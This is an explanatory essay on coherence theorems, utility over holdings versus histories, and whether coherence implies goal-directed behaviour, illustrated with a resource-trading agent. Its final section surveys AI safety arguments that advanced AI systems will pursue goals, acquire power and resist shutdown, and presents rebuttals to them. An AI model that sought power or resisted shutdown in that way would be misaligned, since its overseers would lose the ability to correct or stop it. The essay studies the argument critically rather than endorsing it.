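Suppose a trader passes every test so far. Its exchange rates fit a utility function, it finds the best holding it can afford, and it ranks gambles by expected utility. It might still lack a goal, in that it might not consistently do whatever makes some favoured outcome more likely. Even if it has a goal, its ranking of grain, timber and ore may not reveal it.

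### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximises a utility function that equals 1 if the creature always makes exactly the twitch it does in fact make, given the whole history of the world up to that moment, and 0 otherwise.

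The same construction works for the trader with the field (y, z, x). No utility function over holdings fits its exchange rates, but a function over histories can assign 1 to the history in which the trader goes round the merchant's triangle and pays every fee, and 0 to all others. By that standard, the merchant made the trader better off by offering those trades.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo considers an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent has wasted $150 if utility belongs to states of the world at a moment, but if utility belongs to *trajectories*, meaning whole histories, the agent may simply like going round in a circle. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires utility to belong to states, and that some ordinary goals can't be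 defined that way. If someone wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years, no single moment contains enough information to show whether they succeeded.

Ngo adds that the traveller never returns to quite the same state, because the traveller is older and has new memories. (He later noted that he had lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the broad argument.) Holdings of persistent resources leave out such details, so (11, 10, 9) is the same holding however the trader acquired it.

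The claim that a trader has a utility function is no longer trivial once we specify that the function is over holdings, and with three or more resources it is a very strong claim. The triviality objection therefore doesn't affect the theorems about holdings, but it does undermine the further step from having some utility function to having a goal.

### Valuing only the end

John Wentworth answers the objection by specifying what the utility is about before looking at the behaviour. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, utility depends only on the state at some final time. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the action and the current state fully determine the next state. A *policy* specifies the agent's action in every state at every time.

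If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal *only* in that trivial case. Suppose a trader can switch each day between the three holdings from the merchant's loop, or keep the one it has, and only its holding at the end of the week matters. The table shows four policies it could follow every day.

| Policy | From grain-heavy | From ore-heavy | From timber-heavy | Final values that make it optimal |
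|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate | go to ore-heavy | go to timber-heavy | go to grain-heavy | all three equal |
| Stay put | stay | stay | stay | all three equal |
| Shuttle | go to ore-heavy | go to grain-heavy | go to grain-heavy | grain-heavy and ore-heavy equal, timber-heavy no better |
| Settle | go to ore-heavy | stay | go to ore-heavy | ore-heavy at least as good as the others |

The trader that stays put may look harmless, but it ends the week with whichever holding it started with, though it could have had any of them. That is optimal only if they are all equally good. The general proof goes as follows:

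1. Suppose a policy is optimal for some final values. Working backwards from the end, the value of each earlier state is the highest value among the states the agent can reach from it in one step. An optimal policy always moves to a state with that highest value.
2. Suppose the agent could reach both A and B from either of two states, and the policy chooses A from one and B from the other. Then A must be worth at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, so they have equal value.
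3. If the policy leads from A to the final state a, and from B to the final state b, then a and b also have equal value.
4. These equalities can form chains. If the chains connect every final state, all final states have equal value, and the policy is optimal only in the trivial case.
5. If they don't, sort the final states into groups of equals. The policy's choices between groups can't run in a cycle, because a cycle would have merged the groups. Numbering the groups from worst to best therefore gives unequal values for which the policy is optimal.

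This theorem needs no merchant or money pump, and it tolerates small mistakes. If a policy always comes within some small amount of the best achievable value, an inconsistent choice shows that two final states differ in value by at most that amount. Wentworth says that it is easy to allow for a little randomness in what follows an action, but that the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

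To find an inconsistency using the theorem, we also have to know what the agent would have done in situations it was never in. The inconsistencies the theorem identifies are between choices in different states at the same time, but a single run of behaviour visits only one state at a time. Any single run is optimal if we assign utility 1 to the final state it reached and 0 to the rest. An exchange-rate field provides this counterfactual information because it covers holdings the trader never reaches.

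### A notebook of values

The backward calculation in the first step of the proof can also be used to check an agent's judgments, whatever its goal. Suppose the trader records a value for each holding on each day. It values the grain-heavy holding at 7 on Monday, but values nothing it can reach from there on Tuesday above 5. If only the end of the week matters, these values are inconsistent whatever the trader wants. The trader's goal determines the values for the last day, but the rule connecting each day's values to the next day's depends only on which moves are possible.

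If Monday matters in itself, however, the entries may be consistent. A reward of 2 for having the grain-heavy holding on Monday makes up the difference, just as a summer's use of the boat explained the family's loss of ten sacks. Rewards along the way can reconcile the entries in any notebook. This is why Wentworth thinks coherence constrains agents mainly when they care about things far from their present decisions. He compares this to physics, where a suitable arrangement of charges can produce any electric field, but a field in empty space must obey much stricter rules.

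A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objects that the theorem assumes most of what it is meant to prove. A coherence theorem usually starts with preferences and proves that a utility function exists, but this one starts with an agent that is maximising values attached to outcomes. The commenter suggests that this is why the theorem doesn't need money pumps.

The criticism is partly right. The last step of the proof constructs the numbers from the policy, so they are not an assumption. But the theorem assumes that only the final state matters, and that we already know which differences between final states count. We can use it to check whether an agent's choices fit such a goal, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to have one.

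Wentworth gives two reasons from outside the theorem. His older reason was that people will train AI systems to use resources efficiently, because people care about those resources and can easily measure their use. He now prefers to argue that a system with a large effect on distant parts of the world, such as one that makes and carries out long-term plans, must behave approximately as though it maximised a utility function over those parts. The commenter replies that a system can have preferences about a resource, and long-term plans involving it, without relentlessly seeking as much of it as possible.

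### Wanting more is a premise

The traders in most of the examples always want more of everything. That was an assumption about them, and it does not follow from having a utility function. Consider a trader with

u = −[(x − 10)² + (y − 10)² + (z − 10)²].

This function is as smooth as possible, and it favours mixtures over extremes. The trader's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, so it could not gain at every step of a loop of trades. But its favourite holding is (10, 10, 10), and it gives away anything above ten units of each resource. At (14, 12, 8) its marginal values are (−8, −4, 4), so it would give up a little ore to have someone take its grain away.

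A merchant who meets this trader when it has (15, 15, 15) can take five units of everything and leave it better off by its own standards. This looks like exploitation only if we assume that the trader wants to keep its stock. The usual money pumps rely on the same assumption. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent with circular preferences among three fruits pays a little for each swap. The example also assumes that the agent prefers any fruit to nothing. The payments count as a loss because the money could have bought fruit that the agent wanted.

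The premise that more is strictly better doesn't follow from the fact that a trader can usually throw things away. If disposal is free, having more of a resource can't make the trader worse off, but it may not make it better off either. For a trader that wants ten of each resource and can discard the rest, (15, 15, 15) is exactly as good as (10, 10, 10). More is strictly better only if the trader always has some further use for every resource.

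The trader that wants ten of each arguably has a clearer goal than one that always wants more, because it aims for a definite state and stops when it gets there. So having a goal and wanting to accumulate resources are separate properties, and a utility function over holdings guarantees neither.

### What the resources are for

Even a trader that always wants more may not value grain, timber or ore for their own sake. Suppose that it cares about some end e, such as a bridge, and that w(e) measures how good that end is. Its utility function over holdings is then

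u(x, y, z) = the highest w(e) among the ends it can achieve with (x, y, z).

This function combines what the trader wants with what it can do, and we can't separate the two from its exchange rates alone. It resembles the notebook's entries for a single day, which depend on the final values and on the moves still available.

Different goals can produce the same utility function over holdings. Suppose one trader wants the longest possible bridge and another wants the largest possible warship, and the size of either depends on x⁴y³z³. Both traders then have the marginal values (4/x, 3/y, 3/z), so they make the same trades in every market. Their behaviour differs only once they start building.

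Conversely, exchange rates can change while the goal stays the same. With stores of (40, 10, 5), the bridge builder values a tonne of ore at six sacks of grain. Suppose it discovers another method, which uses mostly timber and produces a bridge whose length depends on x⁴y⁵z. The new method gives a longer bridge with these stores, so the bridge builder switches to it and then values a tonne of ore at only two sacks. An observer who didn't know about the discovery might conclude that the bridge builder's tastes had changed.

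This trader's exchange rates also jump wherever it has equal amounts of timber and ore, because it switches methods there. Either method alone would give smooth rates. Whether an agent's exchange rates are smooth may therefore depend as much on its technology as on its preferences.

### Representation and reality

Some philosophers have hoped that representation theorems would reveal what an agent believes and wants, or show that it ought to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject both hopes because an agent can be represented as a maximiser without being one, just as a cash machine can be represented as a human teller.

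In one example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, understood as dispositions to act, stay the same. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, but still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, although they no longer describe his mind. In another example, drinking a glass of fine whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he pours it down the sink. If a puritan who maximises expected utility could make the same choices, Jones still satisfies every condition in the theorem.

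Meacham and Weisberg argue that we can't bridge this gap by claiming that the utilities in the theorem in fact match those in the agent's head. People regularly violate the theorem's conditions, and there is no evidence about the psychology of the imaginary people who satisfy them. If we instead *define* utilities as whatever numbers the theorem yields, anyone who has utilities maximises expected utility automatically, so telling them to do so is pointless. Saying that agents should act *as if* they maximise expected utility doesn't help either, because it only repeats that their preferences should satisfy the conditions assumed at the start.

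*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* suggests the reply that coherence is about the preferences an agent's choices reveal, which the agent has whatever else goes on inside it. To know whether Irene Adler is safe, we need to know only how Holmes is disposed to act, not what he secretly desires. This is a good defence of using the function to predict behaviour, but it abandons the claim that the function explains or justifies behaviour, which is the claim Meacham and Weisberg attacked.

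The reply also works only for the choices that the function covers. Holmes's preferences, by stipulation, include all his dispositions to act. A ranking of grain, timber and ore covers far less. It does not determine whether the bridge builder and the warship builder will do the same thing once they stop trading.

### From coherence to advanced AI

Writers on AI safety have drawn much larger conclusions from coherence. Thornley sets out the usual argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. Theorems supposedly show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue such strategies, so they will be representable as expected utility maximisers. Many of these writers add that such systems will probably pursue goals, acquire power and resources, and resist being shut down.

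Thornley replies that no theorem establishes the opening premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, doesn't mention dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to support the premise instead, but they rest on substantive assumptions, and Thornley disputes the one about completeness. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* answers that the theorems are real, that they concern agents with a certain kind of coherence, and that completeness is a reasonable assumption.

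Even if the argument for expected utility succeeded, Shah's objection would still apply to the conclusions drawn from it. The twitching creature maximises a utility function without seeking power or anything else. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a LessWrong post, accepts this logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Grace proposes such a connection, arguing that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out, and that coherence concerns an agent's actual preferences as well as its actions. In her example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership no better than the original. Some utility function would rank that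 sequence of choices highest. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have money and a good membership, and only weighs the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

Grace expects such an agent to end up with a more consistent version of what it already wanted. If it was willing to trade anything between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start valuing swapping back and forth. It would then waste less effort working against itself and so pursue its aims more effectively. By the same reasoning, the trader with the field (y, z, x) is more likely to adopt the rates of a function like xyz than to start valuing loops.

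According to AI Impacts, this pressure exists only if the agent can detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and if the likely losses are large enough to be worth the trouble. The agent must also treat the losses as a reason to change. It could instead conclude that losing money is good, since each exchange that led to the loss was good. An agent's makers may feel a similar pressure to change its preferences. Grace does not claim to know how strong these pressures are. She observes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and concludes that her argument doesn't show that advanced AI will pursue goals.

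Her account also makes the result depend on what the agent initially wanted. A system that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays has no inconsistency to remove. The trader that wants exactly ten of each resource has none either, so pressure towards coherence gives it no reason to want more.
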